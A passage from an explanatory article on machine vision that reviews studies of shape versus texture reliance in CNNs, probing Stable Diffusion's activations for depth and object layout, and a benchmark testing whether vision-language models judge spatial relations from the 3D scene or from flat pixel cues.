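Shuffling leaves the texture inside each square intact, so a network that only matched textures should lose little accuracy. The ResNet-50 with basic training lost nearly three quarters of its accuracy on the finer grid, but only about a fifth when the texture was smoothed. Burgert and colleagues conclude that CNNs rely mainly on local shape, and that better training reduces this reliance considerably. The result counts against pure texture matching, but doesn't show that the ResNet-50 with basic training recognised objects as people do. People also did worst on the finer grid, but kept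 far more of their accuracy.

The balance between cues also depends on the task. When the same researchers trained ResNet-50s on aerial photographs, the networks relied much more on texture, which makes sense for categories such as fields and housing. Those trained on medical images tended to rely more on colour.

### How much damage is a fair test?

Burgert and colleagues' own measurements show a weakness in the comparison between shape and texture. A smoothing filter with almost the same settings left about half of the texture in place, while the 6-by-6 shuffle left less than a fifth of the shape. A network might lose more accuracy from shuffling simply because shuffling removes more of the shape than smoothing removes of the texture.

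Jiang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Shape and Texture Reliance with Category-Separability-Calibrated Suppression*, tried to correct for this. They described each picture by a fixed set of measurements that did not come from a neural network. From these they calculated *J*, the spread between categories divided by the spread within them. A high *J* means that the categories are easy to tell apart. The damage from an alteration is then

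damage = 1 − *J*(altered pictures) / *J*(original pictures)

and equals 0 if the categories are as distinct as before. Jiang and colleagues blurred pictures to suppress texture and warped them to disrupt shape, at many strengths, and compared the two at equal damage. All five CNNs they tested kept less of their accuracy under blurring, which points back towards texture.

This does not simply reverse the earlier result, because Jiang and colleagues used warping instead of shuffling, and an ordinary blur instead of the filter that keeps edges. Burgert and colleagues had measured both kinds of smoothing and found that the ordinary blur removes more shape along with the texture. Weaker outlines may therefore explain some of the accuracy the CNNs lost under blurring. The damage score also depends on the chosen measurements, and Jiang and colleagues limit their conclusion to the alterations and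 models they tested.

The shuffling results suggest that CNNs use more than texture to recognise objects. Whether they rely more on shape or texture is still unsettled, because the answer depends on how each cue is removed.

Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*, criticise the shape bias score. The score ignores answers that match neither shape nor texture, so a network that gives the shape answer on 8% of hybrids and the texture answer on 2% gets the same score as one that gives them on 80% and 20%. When CNNs could choose from all their usual labels instead of 16, they named the shape's category on 4% of the hybrids and the texture's category on 21%, so about three quarters of their answers were neither. People had trouble too, and agreed only weakly about which textures they were seeing.

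Kim and colleagues built a new test from pictures that contain only a shape or only a texture. They score each cue by the rank of the correct label in the network's list of answers, giving 1 for first place, 1/2 for second and 1/100 for hundredth. Unlike the shape bias, these scores distinguish a network that uses both cues well from one that uses neither well. In a comparison of 32 ResNet-50s with different training, the more accurate ones tended to use both cues better. The standard ResNet-50 had a texture preference of 0.77 on the old hybrids but 0.49, almost exactly balanced, on the new pictures. The second figure doesn't correct the first, because it compares how well the network does with each cue alone, in pictures where the two cues never conflict.

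Some researchers now word their claims more carefully. *The Shape of Events* (2026) reports that a new training method moved a network's choices on the hybrids towards shape. Citing Burgert and colleagues, it describes this as a change of preference, not as reduced reliance on texture.

### Shape bias in larger models

Vision-language models, which usually combine an image network with a language model, choose shape more often than the old CNNs did. In *Can We Talk Models Into Seeing the World Differently?*, Gavrikov, Lukasik and colleagues (2024) showed the original hybrids to a range of these models and asked which of the 16 categories best described each image. The models' shape bias ran from 52.9% to 73.8%, well above ResNet-50's 22% but far below the human 96%. Rewording the question alone could move the score as low as 49% or as high as 72%, with little effect on accuracy. The models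 evidently had information about both shape and texture, and the prompt influenced which one they used to answer.

The commercial models in that comparison, such as GPT-4V and Gemini Pro Vision 1.0, date from 2023 and early 2024, so their scores are weak evidence about current models. The results also depend on the test. Kim and colleagues found no consistent shape preference on the old hybrids in three versions of OpenCLIP, an open model of the CLIP type. All three preferred shape on the pictures Kim and colleagues made themselves, as did the tested versions of DINOv2, a large model trained on images alone.

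More recent work suggests that models can be good with familiar shapes but not with shapes in general. The University of Auckland's *Blindspots in AI vision revealed in study* (2026) reports that ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, when given clinical vision tests, were excellent at recognising objects but bad at comparing unfamiliar shapes or the lengths of lines. *Shape and Texture Recognition in Large Vision-Language Models* (2025) found that models were much worse than people at matching the same shape when its orientation, colour or texture changed, and struggled most when the shape did not belong to a known category. A model that recognised objects through a general ability to work out their shape should also be able to compare two unfamiliar shapes. These failures suggest that the models' knowledge of shape is tied to the categories they have learned, although they could also be struggling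 with the comparison itself.

People and networks may also use the same cue differently. In *Three-dimensional shape cues affect human and artificial recognition systems differently*, Cutler, Baumel and colleagues studied how shading and shadows affect recognition. These cues helped people mainly with objects seen from unusual angles, where working out the three-dimensional form is useful, but helped networks most with objects seen from typical angles. Cutler and colleagues argue that networks treat shading as one more surface pattern, like texture.

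### Changes that people cannot see

An *adversarial example* is a picture that someone has altered slightly to make a network misclassify it. People often cannot see the change. Buckner describes attacks that alter a single pixel, and others that use one pattern to disrupt a classifier's answers on any natural picture.

In 2019, Ilyas and colleagues proposed a well-known explanation, that the altered features are useful for classification. Ordinary photographs contain faint patterns that predict the category but that people don't notice. Training rewards a network for using whatever predicts the label, including these patterns. Somebody who changes them can change the network's answer while leaving the picture looking the same. Voudouris and colleagues cite this work when they compare image classifiers to Clever Hans and call the classifiers' recognition brittle and unlike that of people.

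If the explanation is right, adversarial examples are good evidence against the claim that networks recognise objects *as people do*, since people's answers don't depend on these patterns. They are much weaker evidence that networks cannot recognise objects, because a pattern that predicts the category in new photographs is a real regularity, unlike a source tag that happens to appear in one collection. Buckner argues that a network's answer to an adversarial example may even be correct. A network that is brittle under deliberate attack also need not be brittle everywhere. *Low-Pass Filtering Improves Behavioral Alignment of Vision Models* (2026) notes that models now outperform people on some kinds of distorted picture.

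Adversarial examples also don't show that networks rely on texture. People can see a texture such as elephant skin, but they can't see adversarial patterns. Kim and colleagues tested 12 ResNet-50s trained to resist adversarial attacks and found no detectable change in shape preference on their new pictures. On the older hybrid pictures, the resistant networks did shift strongly towards shape, so anyone who wants to link adversarial vulnerability to texture preference has to decide which test to trust.

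### Naming the scene but not the object

The background can provide another cue, since an object in a kitchen is more likely to be a kettle than a pillow. Vilas, Schaumlöffel and Roig (2026), in *Contextual Inference from Single Objects in Vision-Language Models*, tested how much two models depended on the background by replacing everything except one object with plain grey. InternVL3.5-14B identified 91% of the objects in the full picture and 76% without the background. LLaVA-1.5-13B improved from 62% to 71% when the background was removed, so the background seems to have hindered it.

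They also asked which of eight scenes, such as a kitchen, a bedroom or a coast, the isolated object came from. LLaVA was right 58.6% of the time and InternVL 53.4%, compared with about 12.5% for guessing. People can do this too, and the models succeeded more often with the kinds of object that help people, such as those found in only one sort of place.

A model that correctly answers "kitchen" may not have recognised the stove in the image. When LLaVA picked the wrong name for the object, it still named the right scene 41.8% of the time, and InternVL did so 31.0% of the time. Each wrong name on the list was an object typical of one of the other seven scenes, so if the models had worked out the scene from the name they chose, these mistakes should usually have led them to the wrong scene. The two answers are still related, since both models named the right scene more often when they had identified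 the object (65.6% for LLaVA and 60.4% for InternVL). Vilas and colleagues conclude that information about the scene reaches the answer partly by a separate route.

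## An image generator: does it represent depth and objects?

Stable Diffusion, an open-source model that makes pictures from text descriptions, draws rooms with receding floors and people standing in front of buildings. Its developers trained the first version on flat pictures, with no information about depth. The ability claim is that the model builds an internal representation of the scene's geometry, such as which parts are nearer, and uses it to make the picture. The lower-level explanation is that it reproduces surface statistics. In photographs, distant hills tend to look pale and distant people tend to look small, and a model that copied enough of these patterns could make pictures that look three-dimensional without representing distance.

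Both explanations predict convincing pictures, so researchers have looked for depth in the network's activations.

### From noise to a picture

Stable Diffusion is a *latent diffusion model*, which means it works on a compressed version of the picture, called a latent. An encoder network turns a picture of 512 by 512 pixels, with three colour values each, into a grid of 64 by 64 cells with four numbers each. The grid has 48 times fewer numbers, and a matching decoder can turn it back into a picture.

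In training, a program compresses a captioned picture, adds a known amount of random noise to the grid and passes the result to another network, the denoiser. The denoiser predicts the noise, and the program adjusts its weights to reduce the error. Making a new picture then takes five steps:

1. The program fills a grid with random numbers.
2. A text encoder turns the prompt into vectors (lists of numbers), which the denoiser receives along with the grid.
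3. The denoiser predicts the noise in the grid, and the program removes part of it.
4. The program repeats step 3 until little noise is left.
5. The decoder turns the finished grid into a picture.

The network is trained only to predict noise. But noise is easier to separate from a picture if you know what the picture probably contains, so representing the scene might help the network.

### Reading depth from the activations

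In *Beyond Surface Statistics*, Chen, Viégas and Wattenberg (2023) looked for such a representation in the denoiser's 16 self-attention layers, where each cell of the grid combines information from all the other cells. Each cell has its own vector of activations, with between 320 and 1,280 numbers depending on the layer. A *linear probe* multiplies every activation by a weight and adds up the results:

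predicted depth = *w*₁*a*₁ + *w*₂*a*₂ + … + *w*ₙ*a*ₙ

Suppose a cell had only three activations, (2, 5, 1), and the probe's weights were (0.6, 0, 0.8). The prediction would be 0.6 × 2 + 0 × 5 + 0.8 × 1 = 2.0. For another cell, with activations (0.5, 7, 0.5), it would be 0.7. Chen and colleagues used labels in which a higher number means nearer, so the probe would place the first cell nearer to the viewer. The same weights apply to every cell, and the program enlarges the resulting map to the size of the picture. The probe separates the main object from the background by computing one sum for each and picking the larger.

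Chen and colleagues generated 1,000 pictures in 15 denoising steps each. They discarded those that were explicit, corrupted or without depth, such as black-and-white comic art, and those with no identifiable main object. Of the remaining 617 pictures, they used 246 to train the probes and 371 to test them. The generated scenes have no real distances to measure, so the labels came from two other networks, MiDaS for depth and TRACER for the main object. The depth probes therefore learned to match MiDaS's estimates, including any mistakes.

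The score for objects is the Dice coefficient, which is twice the overlap between the predicted and labelled regions divided by the sum of their sizes. Two regions of 100 pixels that share 85 would score 0.85. The score for depth is the root mean squared error, where lower is better. Depth is measured in relative units, so comparisons between the errors matter more than the numbers.

| Source of the activations | Object score, step 5 | Object score, step 15 | Depth error, step 5 | Depth error, step 15 |
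|---|---|---|---|---|
| Denoiser | 0.84 | 0.85 | 0.53 | 0.47 |
| Encoder–decoder network | 0.15 | 0.71 | 0.96 | 0.84 |
| Denoiser with random weights | – | 0.30 | – | 0.95 |

The encoder–decoder network handles the same compressed picture but does no denoising. By the last step, a linear probe could locate the main object from its activations fairly well, but still could not recover depth. The finished picture does contain information about depth, since MiDaS can estimate depth from it. The denoiser seems to put that information in a form that a linear probe can decode.

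The network also represents depth and objects early in the generation process. A probe could outline the main object at the second step and the layout of a hotel room by the fifth, when the decoded picture still looked like noise to a person. MiDaS failed on the decoded pictures of the room until step 11.

Chen and colleagues' result is good evidence that the layout is settled early, but not that the denoiser has knowledge its output doesn't yet show, because they didn't compare their probes with the denoiser's own estimate of the finished picture. Subtracting all the predicted noise gives such an estimate at every step, and it may show the layout long before the half-cleaned grid does. In *Probing Physics in Motion Diffusion Models Against Their Own Estimate*, Ghorbani (2026) made this fairer comparison for models that generate human movement. He had set out to find hidden physical knowledge,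 but once he tuned a probe on the model's own estimate just as carefully, adding the internal activations improved predictions of balance and flight by at most 0.01, on scales where 1 is perfect. The exception was how fast jumping bodies fall, where the activations added about 0.08 early on.

### Moving an object by changing the activations

To test whether the denoiser uses this information, Chen and colleagues edited the activations during generation. They shifted the outline of the main object by 90 to 120 pixels horizontally and vertically, then adjusted the activations until the probe's reading matched the new outline. In the three-number example, subtracting the probe's weights (0.6, 0, 0.8) from the activations (2, 5, 1) gives (1.4, 5, 0.2), which lowers the reading from 2.0 to 1.0. They kept the prompt, the starting noise and the network's weights the same.

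They made five such edits for each of the 371 test pictures, changing activations only in the first five steps. The object in the edited picture overlapped with the shifted outline at a median Dice score of 0.69, compared with 0.46 if the edits had done nothing. They then shifted whole depth maps in the same way, editing the first three steps. The median error against the new map was 0.63, compared with 1.02 for the original pictures. They also made a motorbike move across a series of pictures by shifting its outline a little further each time. Editing later steps could not effectively move an object, which fits the finding that the layout forms early.

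The edits show that the information found by the probes influences the picture. Disturbing the activations at random might also have changed the pictures, but it probably would not have moved the objects towards the chosen places.

However, both experiments moved things across the picture, not towards or away from the viewer. A network that represented only where the object and background go in the flat image could pass the object test, and might do fairly well on the shifted depth maps too. Chen and colleagues changed distance only in a handful of examples made by hand, with no overall score. In these, they inserted a second copy of an object into the depth map and gradually moved it further away. A second object appeared in the picture and seemed to recede.

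In some pictures, the more distant object also became blurred, although the researchers had not asked for this. Photographs often have blurred backgrounds, so the denoiser may have learned to connect distance with focus. In one picture the object also shrank, but this is weaker evidence of perspective than it seems, because the researchers had already made the distant object smaller in the edited map. The experiments therefore provide stronger support for the claim that Stable Diffusion represents and uses a layout of objects than for the claim that it uses three-dimensional depth.

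Even a successful edit doesn't establish how the network works. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the internal workings of networks, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) point out that an edit may affect several features at once, or produce the expected behaviour through a pathway the network doesn't normally use. They would count a successful edit as evidence of causal influence but not as an explanation of the mechanism.

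### When the probe does the work

A high score may show only that the probe itself has learned the task. Researchers have two common ways to check.

One check is to train the same probe on a network with random weights, as Chen and colleagues did. Random weights scramble a picture but may not erase it, so a powerful enough probe might still recover the depth. If the probe did nearly as well on that network as on the trained one, the denoiser's training would explain little of the probe's success. The gap between 0.47 and 0.95 makes it unlikely that the probe's power alone explains the result here.

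The other is a *control task*, which Hewitt and Liang (2019) proposed in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*. They were studying probes that read parts of speech from a language model. For the control task, they gave every word in the vocabulary a random label, so that "cat" might always count as category 17. No rule of grammar predicts these labels, so the probe has to memorise them. Hewitt and Liang then calculated

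selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

A linear probe scored 97.2% on parts of speech and 71.2% on the random labels, for a selectivity of 26.0. A probe with an extra layer scored 97.3% and 92.8%, for a selectivity of 4.5. The two did about equally well on parts of speech, but the larger probe could have got much of its score by memorising words. This is one reason to prefer linear probes, although they can miss information that a network stores in a more complicated form.

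Selectivity has its own problems. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) argues that a control task with one fixed label per word doesn't resemble language, where "love" can be a noun or a verb. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) found that accuracy on the random labels dropped substantially when the probe read from an untrained model. If accuracy depended only on the probe's capacity to memorise, changing the model should have made little difference. So high accuracy on a control task may also reflect how easily a probe can identify each word from the activations.

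### Low in the frame, so probably near

A more specific worry about depth is that the probe might rely on height in the picture. A probe could produce a plausible depth map, with near floors and distant skies, from each cell's position alone. Chen and colleagues' probe processes one cell at a time and applies the same weights everywhere, so it can use a cell's height only if the activations encode it.

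A cell's activations do reveal its position in the grid. In *Latent Diffusion U-Net Representations Contain Positional Embeddings and Anomalies*, Loos and Linhardt (2025) trained a linear probe to predict a cell's row and column from its activations. They used pictures of dogs, cats, pickup trucks and volcanoes, and tested the probe on pictures not used in training. The probe was over 90% accurate in the middle part of Stable Diffusion 1.5's denoiser, where the grid is coarsest. That part includes the second decoder block, where Chen and colleagues' 0.47 result came from, in a near-identical version of the model.

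Comparison with an untrained network doesn't remove this threat, because training may be what makes position so easy to read. A direct check would be to predict depth from the row and column alone and see how much the activations improve on that. Another is to shuffle the labels within each position, as *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) does in a study of language models. For pictures, this would mean randomly swapping the depth values of, say, the bottom left cell among the pictures. Each cell would keep its usual range of depths, but the values would no longer match the pictures, and a probe that relied only on position would do equally well with real and shuffled labels. Chen and colleagues ran neither check, so nobody knows how much of their depth score comes from position.

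Position is unlikely to be the whole explanation. The object probe traced people's limbs and the legs of chairs, which it could not have done from position alone. *Exploring Position Encoding in Diffusion U-Net for Training-free High-resolution Image Generation* (2025) found position information in the denoiser at the first step, and attributed much of it to the zeros that the network adds around the edges of the grid. A signal that was there from the start makes it hard to explain why Chen and colleagues' depth readings improved greatly over the first five steps.

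*Probing the 3D Awareness of Visual Foundation Models* gives an example of a model that seems to rely on such regularities. El Banani, Raj and colleagues (2024) trained probes to produce depth maps from the activations of various models. CLIP's maps were blurry and inaccurate, and seemed to reflect little more than rough rules such as "floor pixels are close". The maps from Stable Diffusion and DINOv2 included details like a cow's ear and the legs of a chair. The difference was clearest for single objects photographed from many angles, where rules about floors are little help.

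### Shadows, supports and other views

In *A General Protocol to Probe Large Vision Models for 3D Physical Understanding*, Zhan, Zheng and colleagues (2023) tested seven properties of scenes, using real photographs labelled for each one. They marked two regions in a photograph and trained a linear probe to answer a yes-or-no question about them, such as whether a table supports a sheet of paper or whether a shadow belongs to a particular person. For occlusion, the question was whether two separate patches belong to the same partly hidden object. The scores below give the chance, in per cent, that the probe ranks a random "yes" pair above a random "no" pair, so guessing would score 50.

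| Property | Stable Diffusion | DINOv2 | OpenCLIP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which region is farther away | 99.6 | 99.7 | 99.2 |
| Same flat surface | 96.3 | 94.5 | 92.3 |
| Object and its shadow | 95.4 | 95.8 | 94.9 |
| Support | 92.1 | 92.8 | 90.6 |
| Perpendicular surfaces | 86.0 | 82.1 | 71.8 |
| Occlusion | 84.8 | 84.4 | 81.2 |
| Same material | 83.6 | 83.5 | 78.7 |

The nearly perfect depth scores are the least informative. OpenCLIP scored 99.2, although El Banani and colleagues found only rough rules about depth in CLIP, a smaller model of the same type. Zhan and colleagues asked only which of two regions was farther away and left out pairs whose distances were similar. A rule about floors and walls may be enough to answer most such questions. The question about perpendicular surfaces separates the models much better. The lower scores for occlusion and material could mean that Stable Diffusion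 represents these properties poorly, or that it stores them in a form that a linear probe cannot detect.

If a model represents a chair in three dimensions, we might expect its activations for one of the legs to stay similar when the camera moves. El Banani and colleagues tested this by using the similarity of activations to match points between two views. Stable Diffusion was among the best models when the views were close together and among the worst when they were far apart. With chairs, it tended to match a leg to the wrong leg, apparently choosing one on the same side of the picture. El Banani and colleagues conclude that current models are consistent across similar views but not in three dimensions.

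The position signal may also explain some of these mistakes. Loos and Linhardt warn that it can interfere with this kind of matching, since two cells may have similar activations only because they are in similar places. A model could therefore represent the chair's shape and still fail the test. But models can do better at matching. *Multi-View Foundation Models* (2025) reports that DINOv2's matches drift as the viewpoint changes, while a model trained to keep its activations consistent across views made few errors even at extreme angles.

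### Newer generators

Video shows the same scene from changing positions, so a model that generates video might learn more about the scene's geometry. *How Much 3D Do Video Foundation Models Encode?* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested several video generators. The probe used activations from four frames to predict the 3D position of every visible point, along with depth and the camera's movement. The probe was a small network with four attention blocks, so it could have computed some of the geometry itself. For comparison, the researchers trained the same probe on DINOv2, which processed each frame separately, and on Fast3R, a model built to reconstruct scenes in 3D.

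On videos of single objects, the error for point positions was 8% higher with the best generator, WAN2.1-14B, than with Fast3R. On large, cluttered scenes, it was 24% lower, perhaps because Fast3R had trained on the collection of single objects but not on the cluttered scenes. DINOv2's error on the cluttered scenes was more than two and a half times that of WAN2.1-14B, so the probe alone does not explain WAN2.1-14B's accuracy. Not every generator did this well, and Huang and colleagues did not test whether the generators use the information the probe extracted when they make a video.

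*Beyond the Training Cameras* (Ding, 2026) reports the best test of explanations based on simple picture cues. Ding rendered scenes with a red and a blue sphere and moved the camera around them, adjusting its aim and zoom so that the centres of the spheres always stayed on the same two pixels. Their positions in the frame therefore gave no information about the viewing direction. The spheres' apparent sizes, shading and shadows still changed, so Ding also trained a small network for comparison, giving it only measurements of the spheres and their shadows.

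For camera positions like those in training, the rival was as accurate as linear probes on eight image models, including Stable Diffusion 1.5 and newer generators, so results from those positions alone could not distinguish the two explanations. At positions well outside that range, the rival's average error rose to 63 degrees, compared with 90 for guessing. The probes' average error stayed between 6 and 8 degrees on seven of the models and was 22 degrees on Stable Diffusion 3. These models' activations evidently contain something more general than a few measurements of the picture. However, the probes failed to extend to new camera positions for some other shapes, and with scans of real household objects, the activations encoded direction differently from one pair of objects to the next.

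Ding then tested whether a generator uses this information, as Chen and colleagues had done for object layout. In PixArt-α, a newer text-to-image model, a probe could accurately read the direction of view from the activations, but editing those activations changed the objects in the scene instead of turning it to the requested viewpoint. PixArt-α might still set the viewpoint with a representation that the edits missed, since networks of this kind can store the same information in several places, as Barez and colleagues note.

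## Vision-language models: do they judge relations from the scene or from the picture?

Many vision-language models do well on questions about photographs of rooms and streets, such as which object is nearer or whether one thing stands between two others. The claimed ability is that they recover the layout of the scene, meaning where the objects stand and how large they are. The lower-level explanation is that they judge relations from the flat picture by comparing heights, widths and positions in pixels. In photographs, the object that looks taller usually is taller, and objects whose outlines meet usually do touch, so both processes tend to give the same answer.

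### Five relations and a cue for each

Dan built the CueClash benchmark to tell these processes apart. Each picture is a computer rendering of four to eight objects on a grey floor, drawn from cubes, spheres, cylinders and cones. Every object has its own colour, so a statement can identify it by colour and shape. Any shape can be any size, so the model can't rely on knowing how big such things usually are. The model gets one picture and one statement, for example that the pink cube would fit through the gap between the purple cylinder and the orange sphere. It has to answer "True" or "False" about the three-dimensional scene.

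| Relation | Truth in the scene | Cue in the picture |
|---|---|---|
| closer | A is nearer to the camera than B | A covers more pixels |
| taller | A is taller than B | A is taller in pixels |
| touching | the surfaces of A and B meet | their visible parts are within 3 pixels of each other |
| between | C stands roughly on the line from A to B | the centres of their visible parts are roughly in line |
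| fits | A is narrower than the gap between B and C | A has a smaller pixel width than the gap |

When Dan placed objects at random, the cues for "taller", "touching", "between" and "fits" agreed with the truth on 82% to 99% of statements, so it would be reasonable for a model to use them on ordinary pictures. To make the cues uninformative, Dan constructed scenes in which they mislead, until each cue was right on exactly half of the statements about its relation. True and false statements are equally common among those the cue gets right and those it gets wrong. A model that used only the cue would score 50%, as would one that always answered "True".

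Dan's measure is the *shortcut gap*, in percentage points:

*g* = accuracy where the cue is right − accuracy where the cue is wrong

The gap also gives the share of answers that agree with the cue. Call the two accuracies *R* and *W*. Where the cue is right, a model agrees with it whenever it answers correctly, which is *R*% of the time. Where the cue is wrong, there is only one other answer, so the model agrees with the cue whenever it makes a mistake, which is (100 − *W*)% of the time. The halves are the same size, so

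agreement with the cue = ½*R* + ½(100 − *W*) = 50 + (*R* − *W*)/2 = 50 + *g*/2

OpenAI's GPT-5.5, for example, was right on 96% of the statements where the cue was right and 61% of those where it was wrong. Its gap is therefore 35 points, and its answers agree with the cue on 67.5% of statements. A perfect model would have a gap of 0 and agree with the cue half the time, but so would a model that guessed, so the gap is informative only alongside accuracy.

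The pink cube described earlier is 132 pixels wide in the picture, and the gap is 60 pixels wide. On the floor of the scene, the cube is 1.12 units wide and the gap is 1.85, so the cube fits. Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.6 Flash answered that it does not fit. When they also received a map of the scene from above, all three answered that it does.

### Which relations produce the gap

The table gives results for the 600 statements of medium difficulty, with the models set to low reasoning effort.

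| | Opus 5.5 | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.6 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy (%) | 85.7 | 78.5 | 81.7 |
| Gap, all relations | +21.3 | +35.0 | +24.7 |
| Gap on "fits" | +32 | +65 | +45 |
| Gap on "between" | +45 | +43 | +43 |
| Gap on "touching" | +27 | +50 | +18 |
| Gap without "between" and "touching" | +11.7 | +27.2 | +20.6 |

None of the models relies on the cue alone, but all of them are biased towards it. GPT-5.5 was right on 33% of the "fits" statements where the cue was wrong, which is below the 50% expected from guessing. Each figure for a single relation is based on 120 statements and could be off by about 15 percentage points.

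The results for "touching" and "between" are hard to interpret. In every "touching" item where the cue misleads, one object hides part of another. Opus 5.5 was right on 10% of the contacts hidden behind a third object, but a person might not be able to tell from the same pictures either. With "between", the false statements on which the cue misleads are also the borderline ones, where the middle object is only moderately out of line. Dan therefore treats "fits" as the cleanest case and also reports the gap without "touching" and "between".

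The gap for "closer" was about zero, but a model could have passed by using only height in the picture. Dan balanced this relation for size in pixels but not height, and treating the lower object as the nearer one gave the right answer on all 480 "closer" statements in the benchmark.

### The same scene in other forms

A model might get "fits" wrong because it cannot work out the layout from the picture, or because it cannot reason about gaps and widths even when it knows the layout. To find out which, Dan described the same scenes to the models in text. One description listed pixel measurements, such as the box around each object and the point where it meets the floor. Another added each object's distance from the camera. A third gave the objects' positions and sizes on the ground. To check whether each text contained enough information to answer correctly, Dan also wrote a program that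 applied the benchmark's rules to exactly what the model had received.

| Gap on "fits" | Opus 5.5 | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.6 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Picture only | +32 | +65 | +45 |
| Picture and pixel measurements | +15 | +68 | +42 |
| Picture, pixel measurements and camera distances | +10 | +17 | +20 |
| Ground coordinates, no picture | 0 | 0 | −2 |

With ground coordinates and a numerical definition of each relation, the models answered 99% to 100% of all the statements correctly, and the accuracy gap nearly disappeared. So they can reason about gaps, widths and contacts once they have the layout, but they have trouble getting the layout from the picture. Without this result, the accuracy gap could have come from a general weakness at spatial reasoning. Dan suspects this weakness in five other models, including Llama 4 Maverick and Gemma 3 27B, which never scored above 68% with coordinates,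 and therefore doesn't interpret their accuracy gaps.

But the near-perfect score doesn't support the claim that the models can work out the layout from a photograph, because here Dan had worked it out for them.

With both pixel measurements and camera distances, the program could solve 97% of the "fits" statements, and the models' gaps shrank to between 10 and 20 points. Most of the failure on "fits" therefore comes before the arithmetic. Opus 5.5 drew very accurate boxes around objects when Dan asked for nothing else, so locating objects in the picture is not the main difficulty, at least for that model. Giving it a zoom tool and the means to run code on the pixels reduced its overall gap by only about 5 points.

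Part of the gap on "between" came from differing definitions of the word rather than from perception. Dan counts an object as between two others only if it is within 10 degrees of the line joining them. Even when the models were given exact coordinates, they had gaps of 10 to 28 points, which vanished once the prompt included this definition.

### Maps with too little depth

Dan also asked the models to give each object's position as seen from above, working from the picture alone. Their maps mostly put the objects in the right order from near to far, but squeezed them together in depth. Dan measured the squeezing by dividing the objects' spread in depth by their spread from side to side, then dividing that by the same ratio for the true layout. A correct map scores 1. Copying positions straight from the picture would score 0.61 on the medium scenes. GPT-5.5 scored 0.61, Gemini 0.63 and Opus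 5.5 0.83.

A *constancy index* shows how much of the squeezing a model has undone. If *m* is the ratio for the model's map and *c* the ratio for the copy,

index = ln(*m*/*c*) / ln(1/*c*)

The index is 0 for a copy of the picture and 1 for the true layout. For Opus 5.5, the overall ratios give ln(0.83/0.61) / ln(1/0.61), or about 0.62. Dan calculated the index scene by scene and reports medians of 0.60 for Opus 5.5, 0.07 for Gemini and −0.01 for GPT-5.5. On harder scenes, where a copy would keep only 0.30 of the depth, Gemini rose to 0.37 and GPT-5.5 to 0.12, while Opus 5.5 stayed about the same.

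Squeezed depth could explain some of the errors on "fits", because it narrows any space that extends away from the camera. When Dan stretched the maps in depth and gave them back to the models as text, the "fits" gap was 10 to 17 points smaller than with the unstretched maps. But on the statements where the cue misleads, an error in a model's map hardly predicted an error in its answer. The models may produce maps and answers by separate processes that both rely on the picture.

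### More reasoning, and newer models

High reasoning effort reduced the overall gap by 5 to 10 points and the "fits" gap by 15 to 22. Opus 5.5's "fits" gap fell from 32 points to 10, and GPT-5.5's score on the "fits" statements where the cue misleads rose from 33% to 57%. Gemini's improvement could be due to chance. But longer reasoning doesn't always help with pictures. *Chain-of-Thought Degrades Visual Spatial Reasoning Capabilities of Multimodal LLMs* (2026) reports that prompting models to reason step by step worsened their answers to visual spatial questions.

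Stronger public models than these three existed by December 2026. Because the gaps apply to particular models at a particular setting, and changed this much with effort alone, they are a poor guide to what the strongest models can do.

### Does a gap mean that the model reads the flat picture?

A model that judges from the scene could still show a gap if the statements on which the cue misleads happen to be harder. Dan adjusted for several kinds of difficulty, including how close a statement is to the borderline, how much of an object is hidden and how cluttered the scene is. After this adjustment, the "fits" gaps on the medium scenes were 24 points for Opus 5.5, 56 for GPT-5.5 and 29 for Gemini, all clearly above zero. On the easy scenes, the adjusted gaps for Opus 5.5 and Gemini could be zero. The adjustment cannot account for kinds of difficulty that were not measured.

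Foreshortening is an important difficulty because a gap that runs away from the camera looks narrower than an equally wide gap seen straight on. Dan wrote a program that corrects every width for distance, as a competent viewer would, but ignores foreshortening. The table shows the percentage of medium "fits" statements that the program and the models got right when the cue was wrong, with 30 statements in each column.

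| | Looks narrow enough but does not fit | Looks too wide but fits |
|---|---|---|
| Program that corrects for distance | 93 | 3 |
| Opus 5.5 | 83 | 53 |
| GPT-5.5 | 47 | 20 |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 43 | 57 |

The program does not judge relations from the flat picture, yet its gap is about 50 points, larger than those of Opus 5.5 and Gemini. A large gap alone therefore does not show that a model fails to correct for distance. Opus 5.5 seems to correct for distance fairly well and to have more trouble with foreshortening. GPT-5.5 and Gemini do much worse than the program on the statements that test the correction for distance, so the lower-level explanation fits them better.

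*Size constancy* is the ability to judge an object's real size correctly at different distances. Sun, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Probing Perceptual Constancy in Large Vision-Language Models*, tested it in 155 models, up to the generation of GPT-4o. The models averaged 58% accuracy, compared with 72% for recognising that a shape stays the same from different angles. Accuracy on size rose by about 13 points for every tenfold increase in the number of weights, a steeper rise than for shape or colour. But larger models may also have had better training, and model size accounted for only about 31% of the variation. Sun and colleagues leave open whether the successful models have size constancy in the full sense or succeed because they have seen so many similar pictures.

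People don't fully correct for depth either. Dan estimates from experiments on real scenes that human viewers would score about 0.5 on the constancy index, slightly below Opus 5.5. Dan collected no human judgements of the CueClash pictures, so the human gap on them is unknown. If people had a gap of 20 points, a similar gap in Opus 5.5 would hardly show that it lacks an ability people have, though it would still show that the ability is imperfect.

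The effect is milder in real photographs. In CV-Bench, a set of photographs with questions, models judge which of two objects is nearer to the camera, and in 88 of its 600 photographs the lower object is the farther one. The gap under this cue was 10 points for Opus 5.5, 18 for GPT-5.5 and 22 for Gemini. These gaps and the models' overall accuracy imply that they were still right on roughly 90%, 80% and 77% of the 88 misleading photographs, so they were not using height alone. Dan also rendered scenes with objects on pedestals, where height misleads but the support is clearly visible, and the three models got 16, 16 and 15 out of 16 right.

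The models did worse when asked which of two objects is closer to a third. Where the distances in the picture were misleading, GPT-5.5 was right only about half the time. Dan did not adjust these photographic results for difficulty, so they may overstate the influence of the cues.

### Depth that does not decide the answer

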